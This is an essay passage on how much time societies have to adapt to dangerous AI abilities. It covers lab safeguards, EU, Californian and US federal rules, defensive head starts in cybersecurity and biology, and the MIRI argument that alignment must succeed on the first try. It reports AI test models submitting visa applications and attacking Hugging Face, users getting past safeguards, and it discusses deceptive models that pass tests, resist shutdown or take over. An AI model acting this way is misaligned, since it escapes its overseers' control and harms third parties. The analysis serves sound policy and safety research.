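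If there are only six months to adapt, safeguards are the first thing that would be late. One goal on Anthropic's Roadmap was an automated system that could find ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company set this goal on 19 February 2026 and completed it 229 days later, on 6 October, almost three months early. A developer that needed as long would miss a six-month window by about seven weeks, even if it detected the danger on the first day. It would have to pause for at least those seven weeks, so the strategy would depend on its willingness to let rivals catch up.

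If the window is under six weeks, it can open and close between two scheduled reports. Anthropic's 30-day limit for analysing a dangerous internal model would use up most of the window, and the 30 days start only once the company notices the danger. The 25 days OpenAI needed to reach a conclusion about Astra would use up 60%.

One of OpenAI's signs of Critical self-improvement would come later still. It requires a generation of progress in about four weeks, sustained for several months, so at least two or three generations would pass before OpenAI could confirm it. For an earlier warning, OpenAI would have to rely on its other sign, a research agent better than any human scientist. With so little time, the developer would need to have built the safeguards already, or to stop on preliminary evidence and investigate afterwards.

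## Regulation that follows the technology

A responsible scaling commitment binds only the company that makes it, and that company can rewrite it, whereas a law binds every developer in a country. A careful company then has less reason to fear that careless rivals at home will overtake it. But legislators have to agree on a law, and many of them want to see evidence of harm first. Regulation that waits for this evidence works only if the evidence and the rules both arrive while there is still time to adapt.

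### The case for waiting

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required precautions against catastrophic harm from the most expensive AI models. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

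Rules written early may well cover the wrong things. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act sorted AI systems mainly by intended use and included no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and legislators had to add a chapter on such models during the negotiations. If the EU had passed the proposal within a year, the law would have largely failed to cover the technology behind most of today's worries about catastrophe.

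Early rules can also be hard to undo. Companies design products and hire staff around them, and a company that has paid to comply may want to keep the rules because they hold back new competitors. Governments also worry about foreign competitors. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the Trump administration is trying to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States loses the technology race to China.

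Waiting to regulate makes most sense for harms that are frequent, limited and reversible. If software that screens job applicants discriminates, investigators can study what happened, courts can compensate the applicants, and a new rule can protect later applicants. The case for waiting is much weaker when the first clear harm might be a catastrophe.

### The Collingridge and evidence dilemmas

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can control it easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, the technology has become part of the economy and daily life, and controlling it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car, which thought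 the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. People could see the dust and deal with it at the time, but nobody could have predicted the car's larger effects on society with enough confidence to act on them.

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a similar "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. More testing only partly solves this, because pre-release tests often fail to predict how a model will behave in use.

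The two dilemmas differ in whether a government that waits can still control the technology. Collingridge thought late control would be expensive and slow, but a country can still redesign its roads a century after the first cars. With AI, late control may be impossible, for instance because a developer has already released a dangerous model's weights.

Collingridge himself advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong, and to keep looking for signs that they are wrong. This counts against detailed early laws that are hard to amend, but also against letting companies take irreversible steps, such as releasing open-weight models, while governments wait. A rule that makes companies disclose their test results fits his advice better because it is easy to repeal.

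Another reply is that good evidence may never arrive unless governments demand it, because AI companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) therefore argues that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people find and study the risks. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which is compatible with this view because it mostly makes companies disclose information.

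### How long the EU AI Act has taken

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the Commission proposed it. Its bans on a few practices applied from February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. The main duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026.

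In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The amendment moved the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, more than six and a half years after the original proposal. The postponement took the EU 250 days, which supports the claim that laws are hard to change once in place.

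The postponement lasts 16 months. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will double about 4.4 times in that period, growing about 22-fold. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it will grow about fivefold.

For many high-risk uses, this growth may not matter much. Someone who is refused a loan needs an explanation whether the software is simple or advanced. The postponement also does not change the duties for frontier models. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and the Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. However, the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so it does little about a model that a company uses only internally.

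### Faster rules with less force

California was much quicker. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, Newsom signed it in September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The process took less than a year, or nearly two years counting from when Wiener introduced SB 1047.

SB 53's strictest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. All developers covered by the law must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority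 within 24 hours. The law doesn't give officials the power to stop a model.

The reporting deadlines start only when a company discovers the incident, which can take months. According to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, one of Anthropic's test models submitted a visa application through the State Department's website in May and 19 more in August. Anthropic discovered these and other incidents in late September and told the department on 8 October, more than four months after the first application. The applications were probably not serious enough for SB 53 to apply, but even a 24-hour deadline would have shortened that delay only slightly.

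The federal government chose a voluntary system. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to design a process for vetting frontier models. A developer can let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days for the examination, which some people in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to a lobbying firm's analysis, BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

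The order explicitly rules out a compulsory licence. Developers may ask about models they are still building, but the 30 days depend on a planned release, so the process doesn't cover a model that a company keeps to itself. People familiar with the plan told Dahlkamp and colleagues that it would also exempt open-weight models. Open-weight models were less capable than the best American models, but a check before release matters most for them.

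The government had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Secrecy can stop developers from tailoring their models to the test, but *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) objects that the large companies have seen the rules while open-source developers were mostly left out. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible.

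The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which followed on 29 September, addresses more risks. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor should check the controls, and an independent committee of the board should oversee everyone involved. Because the first layer includes training, the accord covers some models before release. President Trump called it morally binding, but it created no new legal requirements.

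The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

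| Instrument | Main requirement | Who enforces it | Does it reach models used only internally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable general-purpose models | Test models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | European Commission, with fines | Mostly not |
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | California's attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Yes, but only through risk summaries |
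| White House vetting plan | Nothing compulsory; up to 30 days' government access before a planned release | Nobody | No |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | The companies themselves | Partly, because the controls should cover training |

The voluntary schemes were the quickest to set up, probably because no legislature had to vote on them, but they may be less voluntary than they look. After Anthropic reported the visa applications, the task force that oversees the accord announced that companies "must immediately disclose incidents" and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the task force did not explain how it would enforce this or what the penalties would be. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may comply anyway, but it can't know in advance what would happen if it refused.

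Executive rules are also easier to reverse than laws. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and 17 months later revived the idea of review before release in voluntary form.

### Powers granted in advance

Legislators can save time by agreeing on a response before they know when they will need it. A law might allow an official to halt a model temporarily if tests show a specified danger. When the danger appears, the official would still have to understand the evidence and carry out the order, but would not have to wait for a legislature to agree.

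In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used an existing power to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after users reportedly found a way around their safeguards. ChinaTechNews' *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to take both models offline entirely for more than two weeks.

But it also shows the weaknesses of such powers. An order about foreign access also cut off American customers, and it did not address what Anthropic did with the models internally. Officials have to use the powers they have, which may not suit the danger. They might also act on thin evidence, or use a safety power to punish a company they dislike. Legislators can reduce these risks by making orders expire after a few weeks unless a court extends them, and by requiring officials to publish their reasons afterwards.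 These limits would barely delay the emergency response.

A different design makes duties start automatically when a model passes a measured threshold. Computing power is the usual measure because developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the figure in SB 53. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a developer could match a model at SB 53's threshold with a ninth of the computing power, and the law might not cover the new model. The White House plan measures cyber capability directly, which is closer to the danger itself. But a model has to be trained before it can be tested, which can be too late, and the test may miss abilities that the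 testers fail to bring out.

Legislators can also let regulators update the details. The Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a new law, but the European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. Under California's SB 53, a state department recommends new definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

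The usual objection is that this hands important decisions to unelected people. Industry may influence them more easily because few outsiders follow technical rules closely. Under the accord, the companies' own representatives will meet regularly to write the standards, Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. American regulators are also more likely to lose in court if they stretch an old law to cover a new ability, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. And updating rules can be slow, as the AI Act's late technical standards showed.

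### Congress and the next eighteen months

Congress had passed none of this by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported little consensus and a president who opposed regulation.

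States have moved faster, but draft federal legislation from June would have overridden their AI laws for three years, or ten doublings at the newer pace (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). One argument for a single national law is that companies should not have to follow many different ones. The same month, OpenAI proposed a compromise, "reverse federalism," in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). States could then try out rules first, but the federal version would come even later.

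Three newer bills go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act would all set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before each release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Dario Amodei has also called for evaluators inside the companies.

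The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt models almost immediately. But most of its other measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. At the newer pace, the time horizon would double five times, growing 32-fold, before the evaluators' regular work began. Some delay is hard to avoid, because the government has to hire evaluators and write standards, but it could start with the most capable models and add the rest later.

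The emergency powers are therefore the most useful part of the draft for anyone who expects little time to adapt. They would work less well without the evaluators, because officials would have to rely on the companies, whistleblowers or victims to tell them about a danger. The sponsors will also have to start again soon, because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any bill it has not passed will lapse.

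### Which rules could arrive in time

Regulation can follow the evidence within a two-year window if legislators start early and work quickly. A law that took as long as SB 53 would be in force with a year to spare, while one that took as long as the AI Act would miss the window by at least 15 months. The SAFE AI Act would fit only if Congress passed it within six months of the first evidence and nobody later postponed it. The step most likely to fail is agreement among legislators, particularly if they wait for conclusive evidence before starting.

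If there were only six months to adapt, new legislation would almost certainly come too late, and even voluntary measures might. The first signs of the Hugging Face attack appeared on 26 May. The accord's deadline for hiring auditors is 219 days later, about five weeks past the six-month mark. Governments could probably still use existing emergency powers to restrict access to a model, as the Commerce Department did in June, but they could not build a new inspection system in that time.

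If the window is under six weeks, even some fast rules are too slow. A company that took the full 15 days SB 53 allows for reporting would leave officials at most 27 days to respond, and a 30-day review would leave at most 12. Evaluators already working inside the company could save the reporting time, but they would still have to understand what they found. If that took 25 days, as it took OpenAI with Astra, officials would have at most 17 days left. A law meant for this case would have to let officials stop a model, even an unreleased one, on preliminary evidence.

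## Defensive head starts: acting before a capability spreads

An official who stops a dangerous model in one country may gain only months, because another developer will usually match it, perhaps in a country with no law to stop it. In a defensive head start, defenders use those months, while only a few companies have the dangerous ability, to prepare for when anyone can get it. For instance, they can fix the software that a hacker with the same model would attack.

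### Limiting an ability or living with it

Helen Toner argues that governments should delay the spread of a frontier model's dangerous abilities only for a while, and use the *adaptation buffer*, the time before those abilities become widely available, to build defences. Governments can monitor the most capable models by watching a few companies with enormous computing clusters. But keeping a particular ability away from terrorists, such as help with making smallpox, gets harder every year, because smaller and smaller developers can produce it. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin with enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

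*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives a framework for choosing those defences. It divides a danger into five steps: a developer creates an ability, the ability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Measures at the first two steps, such as filters or restricted access, limit the ability itself. Adaptation covers the other three steps, on the assumption that the ability will spread.

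Suppose criminals could use AI to attack hospitals. Avoidance makes them less likely to try, for instance because police forces cooperate well enough to catch them. Defence keeps them out of the network. If they get in, remedy limits the damage through backup power and a rehearsed plan for restoring patient records. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and building flood defences.

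The paper recommends both kinds of measure because limits on AI models are unreliable. Some developers release models without safeguards, and users can cheaply strip safeguards from open-weight models. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after researchers could first request it. Limits also block good uses, such as when a filter meant to keep virology from terrorists also keeps it from students.

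Adaptation has worked before, but slowly. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that seat belts, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving caused road deaths to begin falling around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept growing. By then people had been driving for more than half a century.

### Why the buffer exists and why it closes

At first, only a few companies can afford to train frontier models. They keep the weights and training methods secret, and may let only selected customers use the models.

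All of these barriers weaken over time. The computing needed to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Rivals rediscover the methods, or train their own models on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) calls hostile distillation profoundly difficult to stop. Restricting access to a model also achieves less once a rival offers a similar one to everyone.

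Open-weight models remove most of the remaining obstacles for attackers. The UK's AI Security Institute met few when it tested two of these models on cyberattacks, according to its report *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheapest model did not get as far.

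Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open releases, and researchers can forecast dangerous abilities earlier so that defenders start sooner. But the buffer could disappear without any new model if someone found a technique that made already-downloaded models much better at hacking.

### Three months or seven

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a general index of ability. By this measure, on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

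The 93 days include 29 days after Kimi's release. When Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, the model it matched had been public for only 64 days. The 64-day gap matters more to someone defending a network, because attackers could download Kimi from that date.

The gap looks longer in cybersecurity. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks these gaps on its page *Open-weight models*, put it at six to seven months in October, when GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks.

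The two estimates differ partly because they cover different models. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after Epoch AI made its estimate. They also measure different skills, and progress at the frontier has been uneven. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. A jump like that can widen the gap in one skill while open-weight models keep up in others.

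| Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Best available since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Long simulated cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
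| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

An average can also hide a smaller gap in the one ability that matters. On CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% in August and beat both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). AISI found that open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months for most of 2025. The buffer for cyberattacks may therefore be shrinking, though two studies with different tests aren't enough to confirm it.

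Raschka's figures leave out the time a company has a model before releasing it. That time gives defenders a longer buffer, but only if the company tells them about the model or gives them access to it.

### What defenders did with Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model for cyberattacks, to a small group of organisations whose software many others depend on, including Apple, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. This let them look for flaws in their own code before attackers had an equivalent model. OpenAI gave different levels of access to a wider group of vetted defenders.

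Mozilla used the head start to fix 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla credits more capable models and better techniques for directing them and filtering their reports. Security teams used to aim only to make attacks too expensive for most people, but Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders now have a chance to win "decisively".

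Many defenders are less well equipped than Mozilla. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that Glasswing's first partners are at the leading edge of the software industry, while hospitals, utilities and port authorities have long spent too little on security and compete with banks for scarce specialists. So far, frontier AI also seems to have made flaws much easier to find than to fix.

AI can find software flaws faster than people can fix them because it can search many programs at once, while each repair still needs people. A maintainer has to confirm the flaw, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. Rushing this work can also do harm. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted airports around the world. Once the fix is released, everyone who uses the program has to install it. A hospital may have to test the new version first and take a system out of service, and it may not have staff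 to spare for either.

Publishing a fix also helps attackers find the flaw, because they can compare the old code with the new. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security fixes, and it built working attacks from eight of them on its own. Epoch AI found that attackers wouldn't need a restricted model for this, since GLM-5.3 built working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. People who update slowly may therefore be in more danger after a fix is published than before, and the faster maintainers publish fixes, the more of these opportunities attackers get.

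Tom Uren argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that restricting access to AI models with strong hacking abilities no longer matters much. He agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that organisations must prepare for attackers who have such models. His argument was a little premature in June, since CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models. But jyn's blog post *a year to fix security*, updated at the end of September, argued that Glasswing was running out of time because cheap models capable of dangerous hacking were available to anyone, and that deploying the fixes was the hard part that remained.

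Ee and Kraprayoon think governments should organise that part. Governments would first help suppliers that serve many customers, such as cloud companies, and services whose failure would immediately harm people, such as water and power. They would then pay for tools that ordinary organisations can use and send engineers to install them. ARPA-H, an American health research agency, is already spending more than $40 million on automated tools for finding and fixing flaws in hospital systems. One team will test the tools on digital copies of these systems.

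They also warn against treating the buffer as protection in itself. China's strict COVID-19 controls kept the virus out for about two years, but many elderly people remained unvaccinated, and a wave of deaths followed when the controls ended. Restricting a model also has drawbacks, because it delays useful products, makes the developer's claims harder to check and leaves out organisations that nobody thought to invite.

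### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Defenders usually repair software one flaw at a time, but in December 2026 they faced flaws in the mathematics that protects data across the internet.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

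Other people learned of the problem in stages. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should also resist quantum computers. Eight technology companies supported the call, and British officials confirmed that the discovery was real. The head of Cloudflare, an internet company, wrote that it had received a briefing but couldn't share all the details.

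Secrecy only partly worked. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects early reactions, including one from the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who inferred from the NSA's advice alone that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common method, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He may be wrong, but attackers can make the same inference from advice on what to replace, which gives them a hint about where to look. Vague warnings also confused defenders. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, and that the price of bitcoin plunged.

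The replacement standards already exist, which should save years. But two days before the NSA's advice, Anthropic published a theoretical attack that weakens the mathematics behind two of them. The attack is impractical, and the companies say it is unrelated to the weaknesses they are keeping secret. Even so, some organisations may have to switch a second time, so Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, judges readiness by how easily an organisation can replace its cryptography.

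Installing the new standards takes much longer than deciding to. An organisation has to find every place where it uses the old methods, including in equipment that it can't update. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch in several years' time, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027, at most 207 days after the announcement. Google's target is 2029. The deadline for US federal agencies moved this year from 2035 to 2030.

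Suppose an open-weight model could find the same weaknesses seven months after the announcement, in early July 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI would have just finished, but federal agencies could still have two and a half years or more to go. The real interval might be longer, because the models that made the discoveries were ahead of any on sale. It might be shorter, because the discoveries came some time before the announcement and other researchers now know the weaknesses exist.

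According to the NSA, adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt once they can. New encryption protects only later messages, so it comes too late for any secrets they have already copied.

### Biological defences take longer

Software has a great advantage because a finished fix costs almost nothing to copy, whereas masks and vaccines have to be manufactured and people have to agree to use them. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the first vaccine that December. That was exceptionally fast, and it relied on years of earlier research. Researchers have worked for decades on a universal flu vaccine and still don't have one.

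Toner's suggestions for biology include such broad vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment, better monitoring for new diseases, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Screening is probably the quickest to set up, because it mostly requires rules and software. The others need money and construction long before an outbreak. AI may speed up drug and vaccine design, but it can't shorten clinical trials by nearly as much.

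The time to build defenses may already have run out for some capabilities. Toner thought the buffer for known pathogens had begun when OpenAI reported that its Deep Research system was close to giving novices meaningful help in creating them. Anthropic switched on its safeguards against biological weapons in May 2025, and GLM-5.2 came out 13 months later. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks that could serve both medicine and weapons.

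An open-weight model has therefore probably passed the level at which Anthropic took precautions. A good score on such tasks does not prove that a novice could make a weapon, and trials meant to settle that question have given ambiguous results. But a government that waits for a clear answer before ordering protective equipment will lose its head start.

### A misaligned model is already inside

A head start works against threats that arrive later and from elsewhere. A misaligned model inside an AI company already has the dangerous capability, and withholding the model from the public does not protect the company's own computers from it.

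Defenders would also lose their main advantage if the frontier model were itself the attacker. Toner notes that people can sometimes use frontier models to defend against anything less advanced, but here the defenders would have only weaker models or copies of the one they can't trust. In July, OpenAI models running in OpenAI's own tests attacked Hugging Face. A longer gap between closed and open-weight models would not have delayed them.

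Some preparation helps in both cases. Well-patched software makes a hospital harder for any attacker, human or AI, to compromise, and does the same for the isolated environment in which a company tests its models. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* also applies its framework to losing control of AI, but in its example this happens gradually, as institutions hand over more and more decisions to AI because it seems more efficient. Human approval for important decisions, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers could slow that process, but they would do little to protect against a model that gained control of its developer's systems before anyone outside the company had used it.

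### Head starts of two years, six months and six weeks

With two years' notice of a new ability, large software companies could fix most of the flaws they found and help their customers install the fixes. Governments could fill stockpiles and introduce screening. But two years from December 2026 would end before Google's deadline for new cryptography, and more than a year before the federal deadline. Organisations with little money and old equipment would fall behind first, which is why Ee and Kraprayoon want to help them directly.

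Six months is close to the measured buffer for cyberattacks. A company like Mozilla can do a lot in that time, since it controls its own code and has staff to work on it. If the buffer had started with the announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI could finish their move to new cryptography up to 25 days late. Defenders would fall behind on installing fixes across thousands of separate organisations before they fell behind on finding or repairing flaws, so they would have to choose which systems to protect and disconnect some of the others. Most biological defences that did not already exist would come too late.

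A head start of under six weeks would be only about three weeks shorter than the 64 days Kimi K3.1 Pro left defenders. Mozilla's month of fixes would fit in the shorter period, but many users would not have installed them, and attackers could use the published fixes as a guide. Defenders would depend mostly on remedies, such as offline backups and staff who have practised working without computers. These help no matter which flaw the attacker used, and a hospital can prepare them before anyone knows what the next model will be able to do.

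## One chance only: the view that no feedback will come in time

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI worry most about a misaligned AI far more capable than any human, and they think humanity would get no second chance after building one. They expect many smaller failures first, but they doubt that these will teach people how to prevent the fatal one. They therefore want governments to stop anyone from building more capable AI for a long time.

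### From the treacherous turn to the sharp left turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the *treacherous turn* in *Superintelligence* (2014). A weak AI with bad aims does best by cooperating, because its developers would retrain it or switch it off if it misbehaved. As it becomes more intelligent, it may behave even better, because it better understands what its developers want to see. Once it is strong enough to win, it no longer needs their approval and attacks without warning.

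If an AI can do this, good behaviour in tests is very weak evidence that it is safe. Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 50% chance of being safe. If a safe model would pass the developer's tests 99% of the time and a deceptive one 98% of the time, a pass raises the developer's confidence only to 50.3%.

Yudkowsky made deception part of a broader argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on MIRI's website. He wrote that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time an AI operates at a level where it would kill everyone if it were misaligned. He would accept an AI that could carry out a task with enormous effects and have less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought people would solve alignment within a hundred years if they could retry after every failure.

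*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022), published in the same year, describes a *sharp left turn*. Soares expects that at some point an AI's abilities will start to work far outside the situations it trained on, in fields such as physics and bioengineering, but that its good behaviour will not carry over. His main analogy is human evolution. Humans evolved hunger and sexual desire through natural selection because these helped their ancestors leave more descendants. When humans became intelligent enough to understand this, they did not make having descendants their overriding aim, and they even invented condoms to prevent pregnancy.

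Soares attributes the difference to what training rewards. Accurate reasoning helps with almost every task, so many kinds of training push an AI towards the same good methods. But an AI can reason well in pursuit of almost any aim, so nothing comparable pushes it towards the aims its developers want. He imagines a company that uses video games to train an AI to follow instructions and accept being switched off. The company concludes that alignment was easy. After the turn, the AI still reasons well but starts trying to avoid shutdown. Soares doesn't think the turn requires recursive self-improvement, since humans overtook chimpanzees without redesigning their own brains.

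In Bostrom's case, the AI has bad aims from the start and hides them, so a developer who could read its aims would find the problem. But there may be no hidden plan to find in Soares's case until the AI's abilities have already grown.

### The argument in three premises

Yudkowsky and Soares brought these ideas together for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument has three premises:

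1. Above some level of capability, a misaligned AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, so nobody could correct the failure afterwards.
2. All the evidence people have before then comes from AI below that level, because a real test above it would risk the catastrophe itself.
3. Crossing the level gives an AI new options and new reasons to use them, so methods that worked below it may fail above it.

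Developers therefore have to succeed the first time, using methods that nobody has seen work under those conditions. *Irretrievability* (Yudkowsky, 2026) compares this to deciding whom to trust with a billion dollars. If someone repays a ten-dollar loan, that is very little evidence that they can be trusted with the billion, because an intelligent thief would repay it too and wait for the larger sum.

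A longer adaptation window does not answer this conclusion by itself, because the conclusion is about the kind of evidence people can get. A developer with twenty years instead of two could run ten times as many tests, but all of them would still be on systems below the dangerous level. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky treats the deadline and the lack of retries as separate problems, and thinks either one alone would seriously threaten humanity. Extra time helps with the lack of retries only if people use it to understand AI well enough to predict what will happen above the dangerous level.

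Having one chance doesn't mean that failure is likely. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) points out that the first sip from a bottle of water is also a critical try, because a drinker who was fatally poisoned could not learn from it, but poison is so unlikely that nobody worries. People have also succeeded at difficult things the first time, such as landing on the Moon, by practising under similar conditions where less was at stake. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, which gives the reason to think that such practice won't be enough for AI.

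There may also be more than one critical try. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argues in the comments on *Irretrievability* that each generation of AI will help build the next, and that several generations in a row will have to be aligned. His personal estimate is that humanity would have about a two-thirds chance of passing a single critical try if the usual excess of optimism were the only other difficulty. Even a moderate risk adds up over repeated tries. At those odds, the chance of passing two independent tries is 44%, and three, 30%. When he also accounts for competitive pressure and how little people understand AI, he estimates the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if companies race ahead as planned.

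### Many AI systems at once

One reply to the first premise is that no AI may ever be strong enough to defeat everyone else, because other AI systems will hold it back. Carlsmith separates four ways in which AI could become able to take over:

| Who could take over | Can people avoid reaching this point? |
|---|---|
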